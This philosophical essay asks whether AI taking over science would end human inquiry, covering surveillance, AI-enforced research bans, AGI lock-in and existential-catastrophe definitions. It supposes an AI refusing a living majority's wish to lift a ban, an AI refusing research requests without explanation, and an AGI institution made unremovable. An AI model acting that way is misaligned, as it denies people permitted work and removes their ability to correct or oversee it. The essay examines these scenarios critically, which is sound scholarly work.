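Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world leaves the *semi-anarchic default condition*. In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of people strongly oppose. The world also has no dependable way to solve global coordination problems, and motives vary so much that a few people would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them too. "Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question but thinks nobody should be confident that it is false.

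If a weapon this easy to make is possible, a general defence against it would require constant surveillance of everyone in the world, perhaps before anyone invents it. Bostrom pictures people wearing tags with cameras and microphones, while AI systems monitor the recordings and alert human officers. Other catastrophic technologies, such as a weapon that gives a great advantage to whoever strikes first, would tempt governments rather than individuals and would require much stronger global governance.

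Bostrom says that a complete halt to invention is hardly realistic and would be bad enough to count as an existential catastrophe itself. He would rather slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. In biology, for instance, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order so that nobody else needed a DNA synthesis machine. But whoever controls a system that can stop anyone from building a weapon could also use it to stop anyone from running an experiment.

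### Would the policing make people safer?

*Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* accepts that some technologies could devastate civilization, but doubts that worldwide surveillance by states would help. A government with these powers might become a dictatorship that nobody could remove. Surveillance might also radicalize some of the people being watched, increasing the small number who would use such a technology if they had it. Bostrom acknowledges that other considerations could outweigh the case for surveillance.

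The urn metaphor can also mislead, because one invention can change how dangerous another is. A new vaccine, for example, makes a virus less dangerous, even if somebody designed the virus. Bostrom allows for this, saying that a vulnerability closes once people can afford adequate protection against it. A ban that blocks research into protection could therefore keep the world vulnerable for longer. This argument doesn't apply where no protection is possible, as may be true of nuclear explosions.

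Governments would also need to know which research to ban, and finding out can require doing some of it. A highly capable AI could help by recognizing a dangerous line of work early and declining to assist without explaining why, thereby avoiding Szilard's problem. But a chemist whose request it refused could not tell whether the reason was a real danger, a mistake, or a government's wish to keep a profitable process for itself.

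### A nanny with an expiry date

In 2012 the AI researcher Ben Goertzel published an article asking whether humanity should build a global "AI Nanny" to give people time to understand much more powerful AI before anyone created it. The Nanny would be somewhat more intelligent than people, with access to worldwide surveillance and control of many robots. It would prevent people from developing technologies that threatened its mission, and would help to end disease and scarcity in the meantime. Goertzel presented it as an option worth studying.

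Goertzel meant the arrangement to be temporary, so the Nanny would have to hand over control within 200 years. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand, and it would have to listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its goals.

After two centuries, nobody who had worked in a forbidden field would still be alive, but scientists from permitted fields could probably reopen it, much as engineers relearned how to make Fogbank. The handover is a bigger problem for human inquiry, because the Nanny would pass control to a more intelligent AI, which might leave people nothing to discover even after the ban ended. Nobody else would have the power to make the Nanny keep to its deadline, so whether it did would depend on its builders having got its goals right.

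### Codebreaking in December 2026

A far smaller restriction became public in the United States in December 2026. It concerns encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and payments private. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had told the government they were making unexpectedly fast progress on problems that could help break encryption. The companies hadn't done so, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. This alarmed the National Security Agency (NSA), the American codebreaking agency, and the government asked the companies to pause.

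VandeHei couldn't establish whether they all did. A Reuters story carried by Geo News, *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cites two unnamed people who say they did, with Anthropic holding off since October and Google since November. The same people say the NSA may require security clearances for sensitive cryptographic work in the AI industry and ask to see any significant codebreaking result first. Reuters couldn't determine whether these would be formal rules or who would enforce them.

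In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption used on the internet. The companies are restricting access to the findings and won't publish their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models, including those used internally, from helping to develop new attacks on widely used encryption. They did not mention a pause. The weaknesses don't affect the newer *post-quantum* standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies aim to move their own systems to these standards by the first half of 2027.

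The day before, Goldwasser (2026), in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, had drawn a line between being careful about disclosure and slowing discovery. Shafi Goldwasser, who won a Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports the first because defenders need time to replace a weak system. The second is a mistake, on this view, because people can trust an encryption method only after experts have tried hard to break it and failed. Nor can anyone assume that a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. (Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, as the article discloses.)

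The history of public-key encryption supports Goldwasser's view of containment. British government mathematicians worked out this method, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a secret key, in the early 1970s. They kept the work secret until 1997, but American academics had found and published the same ideas by 1977. Secrecy didn't prevent others from making the discovery, but several years passed before they did. A delay that long may be all the NSA needs if everyone uses the time to change their encryption.

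The restriction is narrow. It covers only part of one subject at a few companies, and universities and foreign laboratories can carry on. It would also be easy to reverse, because the companies still have their models, notes and staff, and the reason for the pause weakens as people replace the vulnerable systems. One of Reuters' sources says that the pause has set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. Christopher Soghoian, a security expert, expects foreign companies to do whatever research Americans can't. In the 1990s, the US government tried and failed to control the use and export of strong encryption.

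The secrecy is more troubling than the scope, because people can't campaign against a rule they have never heard of. The companies began talking with the government in the summer, but the public didn't learn of it until December. VandeHei adds that the NSA examines unreleased models more closely than people knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He approves of this but compares it to "a secret regulatory regime".

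The safeguards on the models also differ from the controls of the 1990s. A mathematician then could work on a forbidden problem with pencil and paper, and officials could stop the work only if they found out about it. If mathematicians become unable to work without AI, a company can stop them by changing which questions its model will answer. Deskilling would make prohibition much easier to enforce, because the authorities would need to watch only the few companies that supplied the AI instead of laboratories.

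### Limiting the AI instead

A government could also leave every subject open to research and restrict how capable the AI becomes. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed something like this on 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want evolving limits on how intelligent AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold. The proposal mentions perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text, as one measure.

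This would affect science differently from the pause in codebreaking. Total knowledge might grow more slowly than it would with stronger AI, but no question would be off limits. Human inquiry could even benefit, because people have better reasons to become researchers while machines still need their help. That benefit would be a side effect, since Altman and Brockman aim to keep people in control and count faster scientific discovery among the benefits of AI. It also isn't guaranteed, because an AI could stay below the limit and still do research better than any person.

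In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary that borrows the proposal's title, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That is fair if a company can raise the limit by declaring its own safeguards sufficient. If an outside body judged the safeguards, the limit might hold for years. Another difficulty is that the limit is "relative" to human ability, so it would get stricter if people lost skills.

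Enforcing a cap on AI might require less surveillance than policing research. Training the most capable models takes enormous data centres, which are hard to hide, whereas a dangerous biology experiment might fit in a garage. But if better methods let people train powerful AI on ordinary computers, inspectors would have to monitor those too.

### How an emergency rule could outlive the emergency

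Most emergency rules eventually end because the rulers who made them die, successors read the rules differently, officials stop enforcing them, or a rival country does better without them. For a ban to have an even chance of lasting a million years, its chance of ending in any given year must be below about 1 in 1.4 million, and no human institution has been nearly that stable.

In *AGI and lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that such stability would be technically feasible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially any intellectual work a person can. They think an institution built on AGI could pursue almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

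The institution would first have to preserve what its founders wanted. The meaning of a written constitution drifts because later judges read old words in new ways. An institution with AGI could store whole artificial minds that understood the founders' intentions and run them again whenever a dispute arose, which would be much like asking the founders.

It would also have to keep those minds from changing. Digital information allows this because a computer can compare many copies and repair any that disagree with the majority. Suppose each copy has an independent chance *p* of getting a particular binary digit wrong between checks. With three copies, the chance that the majority is wrong is

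3p² − 2p³

If *p* is 1%, that comes to about 0.03%. With 11 copies the chance is about one in two billion, and with 41 it is roughly 2 in 10^31. The institution could make its decisions the same way, by putting each case to many copies and resetting any that had drifted.

Finally, the institution must be impossible to overthrow. A human dictator depends on soldiers, police and taxpayers, who may stop cooperating, but AI systems could replace them all. If most of the world's powers agreed to create the institution and gave it enough force to defend itself, there would be no outside rival either. *What is lock-in* gives Riedel's definition of the result: values are locked in when an AGI *singleton*, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, has values that don't change.

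A fifty-year ban enforced by AI could become permanent if its drafters forgot to include the deadline, or if they wrote that it should last "until the research is safe" and defined safety so strictly that nothing could ever qualify. But founders could use the same technology just as well to lock in a good rule, such as a requirement that every generation vote on every ban.

### Can anything be that stable?

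Nobody can test a prediction about the next million years. *Weak point in “most important century”: lock-in* takes the possibility of such stable societies seriously but calls its own main case for it "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman supply much of the missing detail, but they argue that lock-in is feasible, which is a weaker claim than saying it is likely.

The error-correction arithmetic is also less reassuring than it looks, because it holds only if the copies fail independently. A fault in the original design would be in all 41, and a single clever attack might corrupt them all. Even perfect copies would face cases that the founders never imagined. The stored minds would have to decide, for example, whether a ban on "research" covers a child who breeds beans to see which grow tallest, and their answers might depend on how someone phrased the question.

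Rivals would be hard to eliminate. The NSA is dealing with three domestic companies and may still be only months ahead of foreign laboratories. Any country that ignored a ban on research could gain better medicines and weapons, so the countries that obeyed would be under pressure to drop it. The ban could be secure only if an institution powerful enough to resist that pressure already existed.

Safety is also a poor reason for banning *all* human research. It might justify closing parts of biology for a very long time, but hardly astronomy or the history of medicine. To justify a total ban, an authority would have to believe that almost any unsupervised research could lead to a black ball. Even then, it would probably want its own AI to continue the research in secret to deal with new diseases and other threats, so total knowledge would keep growing despite the ban on human research.

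### Whose wishes count?

Suppose a generation bans a field of research and tells an AI to enforce the ban. Three hundred years later, most people alive want to lift it, and the AI refuses. The AI is no longer aligned if it is supposed to serve the living. But if it is supposed to serve the founders, it is still doing what they asked, and it would pass Großmann's test, which judges a system by a standard set beforehand. An AI that served only a ruling group could likewise be perfectly aligned with that group while keeping everyone else from doing research.

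The founders might reply that they foresaw this. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore his later pleas for release, and a good sailor obeyed the first order. But unlike Ulysses, who bound only himself, the founders bound people who weren't born yet and never agreed to it. Constitutions do that too, though they usually let later generations amend them.

An AI that serves each living generation in turn could therefore maintain a ban forever only if every generation kept wanting it, or would want it if properly informed. Goertzel's Nanny relies on a similar idea, since it must avoid what people would oppose if they knew about it. The AI might honestly conclude that people would support the ban if they knew the danger. But if the danger were a true black ball, the AI couldn't publish its evidence without also revealing how to create the technology.

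The AI could show the evidence to a small panel of people, chosen by the public and replaced every few years, much as governments now give security clearances to legislators who oversee spies. Panel members would need enough scientific training to tell whether the AI was right, so some people would still have to be able to do the banned research.

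## An oracle that answers every question: what is human inquiry worth?

Overseeing a powerful AI gives people a practical reason to keep learning science. But if the AI had proved trustworthy, whether people would lose anything by giving up research would depend on what human understanding and inquiry are worth apart from their uses.

Heidari and Mohseni imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but explains nothing, which sets aside most of the practical doubts. *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* (2022) describes an earlier version, which predicts the outcome of every particle-physics experiment and the products of every chemical reaction. According to that paper, scientists would still want to know how the oracle reached its predictions. They probably would, but many people also badly want to know how a conjuring trick works, and wanting to know something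 doesn't make it valuable.

### What the oracle leaves out

The first four odd numbers, 1 + 3 + 5 + 7, add up to 16, which is 4 × 4. In general, the first *n* odd numbers add up to n². The oracle can tell someone that this is true, but drawing the sum with dots shows why. One dot plus three more in an L shape makes a two-by-two square, five more make a three-by-three square, and so on. Someone who has made the drawing can also adapt it to even numbers, which build up rectangles instead, so 2 + 4 + 6 = 3 × 4.

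The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding why something is true as a set of abilities. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology*, these abilities include following another person's explanation, putting it into one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. The person with the dots has all of these abilities, while the person who only asked the oracle may have none.

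Heidari and Mohseni want a whole community to have such abilities. They define *durable collective human understanding* as a community's "shared grasp of how and why the world works", which its members pass on to newcomers. People show that grasp by explaining, predicting and contesting claims about the world, and human values determine which understanding is worth pursuing. No single person has to understand everything, but an archive isn't enough, because each generation must acquire the abilities again. The community must also be able to keep using them without depending wholly on one AI system.

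This ideal includes human understanding and part of human inquiry, since people would still choose the questions. It is less clear that they would need to find the answers themselves.

### Three reasons, and what alignment does to them

Heidari and Mohseni give three reasons for wanting this kind of understanding. The first is that understanding something is an accomplishment that is good in itself. The second is that people who understand the systems they rely on can notice and correct failures. The third is collective self-determination. A society governs itself only if its members can decide together what to pursue, and they can't contest what they don't understand.

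They concede that the instrumental reason would weigh less if people solved alignment and could verify that they had, while the other two would weigh as much as before. (Claude drafted the passage containing this concession from points Heidari supplied, and Heidari edited it, as the paper discloses.) This is a large concession, because the instrumental reason is the one most likely to persuade somebody with no interest in science. But that reason would still carry some weight, because even a perfectly aligned system could break down, and people would need some understanding to verify its alignment in the first place.

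A different objection to the self-determination reason is that an AI that knew human values perfectly should be allowed to choose the research questions. Heidari and Mohseni compare this to an AI that can predict an election with certainty. Its prediction couldn't replace the vote, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting. Similarly, a community partly forms its values by arguing about what to study, and relying on even a correct forecast of its decision would skip that process.

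The comparison works well for choosing the goals of research, but not for doing the research. Voters choose a government without running its ministries. They do need to understand their options, but people can understand options they couldn't have discovered themselves. A patient, for example, can make a good choice between two treatments after a doctor explains them.

### What to hand over, and what to call it

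Heidari and Mohseni derive a test from these reasons for delegating a research task to AI. The scientific community must still be able to understand, defend and contest the results independently, and keep the skills to do so. Humans must still judge which questions matter and what the findings mean for people, and be accountable for those judgments.

How much a researcher may delegate to AI under this test depends on where the understanding comes from. In a review of a well-organized literature, it comes mostly from putting the findings together, so AI can search for the papers. In ethnography, the researcher's relationship with the people being studied is the method, so replacing the researcher changes the study. AI can do much of the work of checking whether results reproduce. Beginners should do the skill-building work themselves until they are competent.

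Nobody can see whether a researcher had an idea before asking an AI, so a rule about that would be hard to enforce. Heidari and Mohseni would test the person instead, through oral examinations, job talks and live analyses, which would also give people a reason to practise.

Scientists would also label results as verified or understood. A *verified* finding is one that researchers have checked by accepted methods, such as replication or formal proof. An *understood* finding is a verified one that people can also explain, defend and contest. In medicine, lithium's effectiveness is verified but not understood, since trials have shown that it works but nobody fully knows how. The Riemann hypothesis has had the same status since November, when computers checked a proof that nobody can yet explain. Papers would state whether any human can explain an AI-found result, and whether their own arguments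 rest on findings that nobody understands. Scientists would try first to explain the findings that would cause serious harm if they were wrong, or on which many others depend.

The labels would let a field measure how far understanding had fallen behind, but understanding can keep growing even as the backlog does. Suppose AI verifies 1,000 results a year in a field and people manage to understand 200 of them. The backlog grows by 800 a year and the share that people understand falls toward a fifth, yet people still understand 200 more results each year. Human understanding would stall only if that number dropped close to zero.

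### Lives, experts and machine colleagues

Suppose a disease kills 500,000 people a year, and AI working alone would find a cure two years sooner than a team that insisted on understanding every step. Waiting for that understanding would mean a million more deaths. In *Are Researchers Being Replaced by Artificial Intelligence?*, Salatino, Scherp and colleagues (2026) ask whether people would trade human involvement in science for a cancer cure that tests confirm but nobody can explain. They say they deliberately exaggerated the risks, but the trade is real.

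Heidari and Mohseni would let doctors prescribe the cure at once, because their labels restrict only what scientists may call understood. They would also allow an urgent-need track, in which AI takes over the research itself when the stakes are exceptional and the people affected, or their representatives, approve it democratically. The results would get priority for later explanation. They admit this still has a cost, because money spent on explaining a drug that works can't also pay for finding a new one.

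The exception could also become the usual practice. Cancer kills around ten million people a year, so the stakes in cancer research are always exceptional, and a public that voted on each project might reasonably choose speed every time.

Another objection is that scientists have always depended on experts whose work they can't check. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, describes the common view that this dependence requires trust, and that people can trust only agents who answer for their actions. Opaque AI doesn't fit this view. Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies that instead of trusting the AI itself, scientists need good evidence that it is reliable in a given setting, gathered properly by trustworthy researchers. Ortmann's example is AlphaFold2, which predicts protein structures.

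Heidari and Mohseni accept that reliability may be enough for knowledge. They object that when scientists rely on a human expert, somebody in the community understands the matter and can answer questions about it, whereas with an opaque AI perhaps nobody does. Both sides can be right, since Ortmann defends using the results and Heidari and Mohseni ask what people understand. An AI that explained its results well enough for somebody to challenge them would satisfy both.

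If the AI can explain and criticize scientific claims, the scientific community might count it as a member and its understanding as part of the community's own. Heidari and Mohseni don't rule out membership for future systems, but they answer that science serves human ends and that people can't contest claims about the world that only the AI understands.

This reply makes sense if the point of understanding is self-determination, but it fits the intrinsic reason less well. If understanding how the world works is good in itself, then an AI's understanding might be too, at least if the AI is conscious. Someone who values understanding wherever it occurs could think that the world would contain more of it after machines took over science.

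The last objection is that people often lose understanding without much harm. Few physicists can derive the results their instruments rely on, and few researchers could do by hand what their statistical software does. Heidari and Mohseni point out that in the past the understanding usually moved to other people, such as toolmakers and specialists. AI can take over a task without leaving the understanding with anyone, and it can take over the checking as well. But this difference supports only the fairly modest requirement that some people still understand the work and can check it. A few hundred specialists in each field might meet that requirement while everyone else consulted the oracle.

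### Progress, knowledge and achievement

Philosophers of science had a version of this dispute before AI made it pressing. In 2007 Alexander Bird argued that science progresses by accumulating knowledge. In 2016 Finnur Dellsén replied that it progresses when scientists grasp how to correctly explain or predict more aspects of the world. One of Dellsén's examples is Einstein's 1905 explanation of Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny particles in a liquid. Dellsén counts the explanation as progress straight away, even though people already knew about the jittering and the theory of molecules that Einstein used to explain it was not yet established knowledge.

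If people learn the oracle's answers, their science is progressing faster than ever by Bird's standard but has nearly stopped progressing by Dellsén's. The words "or predict" in Dellsén's definition leave a little room for argument, because people with an oracle can get any prediction they want, even though they don't grasp how to make one.

Someone could accept Dellsén's use of the word "progress" and still ask why understanding is worth having once we have the medicines that knowledge makes possible. Jonathan Kvanvig argued in 2003 that understanding, which he describes as grasping how pieces of information fit together, is worth more than knowledge. Pritchard (2008), in *Knowing the answer, understanding and epistemic value*, also argues that understanding has a distinctive value and is the proper goal of inquiry.

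Duncan Pritchard explains that value in terms of achievement, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. In one example, a surgeon with early signs of dementia forgets which blood vessel to use in a heart bypass and picks a suitable one by luck. The patient does as well as if the surgeon had chosen by skill, yet most people would admire the skilful operation more. Pritchard concludes that success through ability has a value beyond its results. A person can gain knowledge with almost no ability, by asking someone reliable, whereas understanding always takes significant skill or overcoming a significant obstacle. So understanding always has this extra value, and knowledge only sometimes does.

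The claim that understanding is always hard to get is doubtful. A child who sees the drawing of the dots may understand the rule about odd numbers in seconds, if that counts as understanding, and a superb AI teacher could make understanding easier still. People who value understanding itself should welcome such a teacher, but those who value the struggle to reach it have reason to worry that it would explain things too well.

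Pritchard's argument also leaves open how much an achievement is worth. Counting every blade of grass on a lawn takes skill and patience, so it has some value as an achievement, but nobody would mourn if people stopped doing it. To show that the end of human science would be a great loss, one has to explain why scientific achievements are worth so much more. A natural answer is that scientists discover important things nobody knew, but they would no longer do that if an oracle could answer every question.

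### Finding an answer that already exists

Terence Tao told The Atlantic in February (quoted in Crooked Timber, 2026) that using AI tools is like taking a helicopter to the site, because people reach the destination but miss the journey, which was part of the value. Climbers still walk up mountains whose summits a helicopter could reach. Can people keep investigating in the same spirit when they could just ask an AI for the answer?

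Danaher and Nyholm (2020), in *Automation, work and the achievement gap*, judge an achievement by the value of the result, the person's own contribution to it beyond luck, the effort or dedication it took, and how voluntary it was. They argue that automation mainly threatens the first three and so creates *achievement gaps*, even for people who keep their jobs. A worker who carries out a machine's plan loses the creative part of the work. One who only maintains the machine is like a musician's road crew, who are useful but don't perform.

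Lee Sedol retired from professional Go in 2019, three years after losing to AlphaGo. He said that even if he became number one, he would no longer be at the top. By then, professional Go players as a group were making better moves than ever. Evidently people can gain skill from a machine while one of the best of them stops seeing any point in playing.

A mathematician who works out a result already available from the oracle adds nothing to total knowledge, but the work still involves effort, skill and free choice. Danaher and Nyholm count Lee's championships as achievements, although they think winning at Go is neither good nor bad in itself. By the same reasoning, rediscovery would be an achievement, though a smaller one than discovery.

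An oracle would diminish the worth of human inquiry more by making it unnecessary than by finding the answers first. The academics behind public-key encryption still get credit for it, although government mathematicians had secretly discovered it earlier. The academics couldn't have looked the answer up, and the public needed someone to find it. With an oracle, anyone could look it up, so a researcher would have to choose not to. Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, describes a related loss that Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther call a *striving gap*, in which people can no longer rationally intend to bring about valuable results because fully automated systems will do it anyway.

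Scripter accepts that automation closes off some achievements but doubts that it must reduce the total, because it may help people achieve other things. An oracle that answers every question would leave people few chances for achievement in research. They could still write music, raise children or explain the oracle's answers to one another, and some might do these things better with its help.

In *The Grasshopper* (1978), the philosopher Bernard Suits imagines something close to this situation, a utopia where machines provide everything and computers already hold all scientific knowledge. One inhabitant, William Seeker, wants to investigate anyway, so he doesn't look up the solutions, just as someone doing a crossword ignores the answers at the back. Suits concludes that Seeker is playing a game, and that games are what people in utopia would live for. But the book's hero fears that the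 inhabitants would come to think a life of mere games was hardly worth living.

### Purpose in a solved world

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom asks what people would live for if technology could do everything better than they can. Machines would first make paid work unnecessary, which Bostrom calls *shallow redundancy*. *Deep redundancy* would also undermine many of the things people do in their free time. Exercise loses much of its point if a pill makes people fit, and so does studying if a machine can put knowledge straight into the brain.

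Bostrom describes several ways life could still be worthwhile. People could feel far more pleasure than they do now and have richer experiences, including the appreciation of beauty and truth. They could do things for their own sake and set goals they can reach only by their own efforts, as players do when they accept the rules of a game. Other people and traditions could also give them reasons to act. For example, if a friend wants you to work something out by yourself, an oracle can't do it for you.

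Amateur science could still flourish alongside the oracle. A club might agree to reconstruct chemistry without its help, and the members could enjoy the work, become skilful and admire one another's ingenuity. Human inquiry would then continue as a pastime, without the kind of purpose that a medical researcher has today, when patients will die unless somebody finds the answer.

That kind of purpose exists because something is wrong. Doctors found great purpose in fighting smallpox until the disease was gone, but it would be monstrous to bring it back so that they could fight it again. When research exists to relieve suffering, losing that purpose seems acceptable if the research succeeds. The argument is weaker for a question such as what happened before the Big Bang, because nobody suffers from not knowing the answer and the search itself was much of the attraction.

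### A project shared between generations

An achievement belongs to the people who accomplish it, but science also connects people who never meet. Robert Adams offers a way to value that connection in *Should Ethics Be More Impersonal?* (1989), a response to Derek Parfit, who compared possible futures mainly by how many people would live in them and how good their lives would be. Adams would rather base ethics on people's shared commitment to humanity's future, which he describes as "a vast project, or network of overlapping projects". The project includes the potentially endless quests for scientific knowledge and philosophical understanding, the arts, the hope for a more just society, and people's wish that their grandchildren will have grandchildren.

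For Adams, it matters how humanity reaches a good future as well as how good that future is. People care about the shape of their lives, not only about how each moment feels, and Adams thinks they can care about the shape of human history in the same way. A future in which everyone is content but nobody continues anything that earlier generations began could therefore be worse than it would seem if judged by its quality of life alone.

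Bostrom quotes this passage to show that people who reject utilitarianism also have reason to prevent existential catastrophes. The passage gives a clearer reason than achievement does to regret the end of human inquiry, because everyone who had hoped the work would go on would share the loss. But science is only one of the projects Adams lists, and people who had stopped doing research could still pursue justice, make art and raise children. Machines might also carry on the quest for knowledge as humanity's heirs. It is hard to tell from what Adams wrote whether that would continue the project or replace it.

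Finishing a project is also different from abandoning it. If the oracle knew everything worth knowing, the search for knowledge would be finished, though not by human effort. But the search for understanding would be only beginning, because people would have the answers without knowing why they were true.

Adams adds that even beings from another planet would owe the human project respect if they had some understanding of it. An aligned AI might be in a similar position. A considerate friend who has finished a detective novel doesn't reveal the ending, and an AI could likewise let people choose which questions to answer themselves. It might do this with much of pure mathematics, but it couldn't with a cure for cancer.

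### If only pleasure or preferences matter

Hedonists think only pleasure and suffering matter in themselves. On that view, research is worth the pleasure it gives, plus the happiness and relief its results bring. If the oracle supplies better results, and people enjoy other things as much as they once enjoyed research, nothing has been lost. A hedonist could even welcome the change, since research is often frustrating.

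The standard reply draws on a thought experiment Robert Nozick published in 1974. He imagined a machine that could give you any experiences you like, so you might believe you were making a great discovery while floating in a tank. Many people say they wouldn't plug in, which suggests that they want to make discoveries, not just feel as if they had. But their refusal may partly reflect attachment to the life they know. In 2010 Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, and many chose to stay.

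Other philosophers think what matters is whether people get what they want. Bostrom notes that an existential catastrophe would frustrate many strong preferences. Losing human science would also frustrate some, especially those of scientists. How bad that is depends on whose preferences count. A generation that grew up with the oracle might have no wish to do research, so its members would get what they wanted, while earlier people who hoped their descendants would keep exploring would not. A common version of this view counts only what people would want if they were well informed, but people who have never tried to solve a hard problem may not be able to tell whether they want to until they try.

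### A real loss, or most of what matters?

Hedonism is the only one of these views on which the end of human inquiry might be no loss. The others give some reason to regret it, but they don't imply that the future would lose most of its value.

Suppose that the good things in a future simply add up, with human inquiry worth *I* and everything else worth *R*. Losing inquiry then removes

I / (R + I)

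of the total. If inquiry is worth a tenth as much as everything else, people lose about 9%. They lose more than half only if inquiry is worth more than love, health, friendship, art and every kind of pleasure combined. Even someone who loves science may find that hard to believe.

The value of a future might not be a simple sum of its parts. Other goods may be worth little without inquiry, in which case the value is closer to R × I, and a future with no human inquiry could be almost worthless however pleasant it was. But perhaps one person in a thousand does research for a living today, and for most of history nobody did, so if a good life required research, hardly anyone would ever have had one.

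Defenders of inquiry can reply that it includes more than professional science. A parent who works out why a baby is crying is investigating, and so is a cook who changes one ingredient at a time. People can also take pride in living in a society that is finding things out, even if they never enter a laboratory. On this broader view, nearly everyone has had some share in inquiry, so past lives are no longer evidence that people can do well without it.

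Uncertainty about value is a reason for caution. Bostrom considers a loss of biodiversity that harms no person or animal. Someone who isn't sure whether that would be bad, but is sure it wouldn't be good, has a reason to prevent it. The same reasoning supports keeping human inquiry alive where doing so requires little sacrifice. This reasoning can't settle cases in which human research would delay a cure, because having the cure earlier is plainly good. Bostrom also suggests that people may be badly confused about what is valuable, and should preserve their ability to find out. An oracle could tell them the answer, but they might have to do some moral thinking themselves to recognize it as right.

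How much people would lose depends partly on how far the AI's help extends. If it took over only scientific research, people would still work things out at home, at work and with their friends, and the end of human science could be a serious loss that left most of life intact. If it also answered everyday questions, such as why a baby is crying, before people had begun to wonder, very little inquiry of any kind would remain.

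## Five futures tested against the definitions of existential catastrophe

Whether the end of human science would amount to an existential catastrophe depends on what else happens, so the definitions are easier to apply to whole futures than to science alone. An aligned AI might bring about, or fail to prevent, any of these five:

| Future | What happens | Total knowledge | Human understanding | Human inquiry |
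|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Guidance | AI makes the discoveries, while people follow them and choose what to study | Grows | Grows | Continues in part |
| B. Retirement | AI makes the discoveries, and people live well without following them but could relearn how | Grows | Stalls | Stalls |
| C. Breakdown | Retirement lasts until the AI fails, and people can't rebuild what they have lost | Shrinks | Stalls | Never recovers |
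| D. Ban | An enforced rule stops all discovery for good, by machines as well as people | Stalls | Limited to old results | Limited to old results |
| E. Exclusion | AI makes the discoveries, and people can never take part again | Grows | Stalls | Stalls |

Unlike retirement, guidance takes some discipline, because people have to keep studying things that machines could handle alone. Exclusion requires some barrier. For example, an AI's founders might fear dangerous experiments and order it to let only machines do research.

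### Applying Bostrom's classes

Guidance is no catastrophe. Machines move civilization toward technological maturity, and people keep the understanding they need to change course.

The ban is the clearest catastrophe of the five. It seems best described as permanent stagnation, specifically the kind Bostrom calls *plateauing*, in which progress levels off far below maturity. Whether humanity has stagnated is a purely factual question, so it doesn't matter whether people under the ban are happy. A civilization with a superintelligent AI enforcing the ban might instead count as already mature, because it could quickly develop the most advanced technologies if it chose to. It would then be wasting its capabilities, and judging that to be a flawed realization would require a value judgment. But a civilization that can never lift its ban can't really choose to develop those technologies.

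How breakdown is classified depends on when the AI fails. If it fails before civilization reaches maturity, the result is an *unrecovered collapse*, another kind of permanent stagnation. If it fails afterwards, the class depends on whether the failure was bound to happen. Bostrom calls it *ephemeral realization*, a kind of flawed realization, when a good start is doomed to decay, and subsequent ruination when later events destroy prospects that really were good. A civilization that depends on one machine nobody can repair may be a case of ephemeral realization, unless the machine can repair itself.

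Retirement and exclusion can't be permanent stagnation, because Bostrom's "humanity" includes the machines, and they keep making discoveries.

They could still be flawed realizations. Retirement doesn't qualify, because people could repair the flaw by relearning science. Exclusion can't be repaired, so whether it qualifies depends on how much of the future's value is lost along with human inquiry.

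The answer may depend on the machines as well as the people. In Bostrom's main example of a mature civilization that wastes its abilities, machines that aren't conscious have replaced biological minds, so nobody enjoys the wealth. Suppose a few billion contented people live on Earth while machines settle the galaxy. If the machines feel nothing, most of the galaxy's resources produce nothing of value, even if everyone on Earth is a scientist. If the machines are conscious and enjoy research, the future might contain far more understanding than the present.

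Someone who doubts that exclusion would be a catastrophe can still call it an existential *risk*. Bostrom counts cases as existential risks too when we know what will happen and reasonably judge that it might be existentially bad, even if it is not. Someone who gives a 5% chance to the view that a future without human inquiry is almost worthless should give exclusion at least a 5% chance of being a catastrophe.

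### Ord's definition and the desired dystopia

In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. He says that losing this potential means "getting locked into a bad set of futures". He describes three kinds of existential catastrophe: extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, and an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilization survives in a terrible form "with little or no value".

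None of these is simply a halt in technology, so the ban is harder to classify than it was under Bostrom's scheme. It would have to count as a dystopia, and whether it does depends on one's moral theory. *Dystopia*, an entry in the Effective Altruism Forum's topic guide, considers a world in which everyone permanently lives as well as the most privileged people in today's richest countries. Most people would probably call that a triumph, but classical utilitarians might call it a dystopia because a world designed to maximize happiness would contain enormously more of it.

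Breakdown also becomes less clear-cut. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2024) takes Ord's "collapse" to mean a permanent return to life without farming. A society that still farmed, traded and wrote books but could no longer do science wouldn't have collapsed in this sense.

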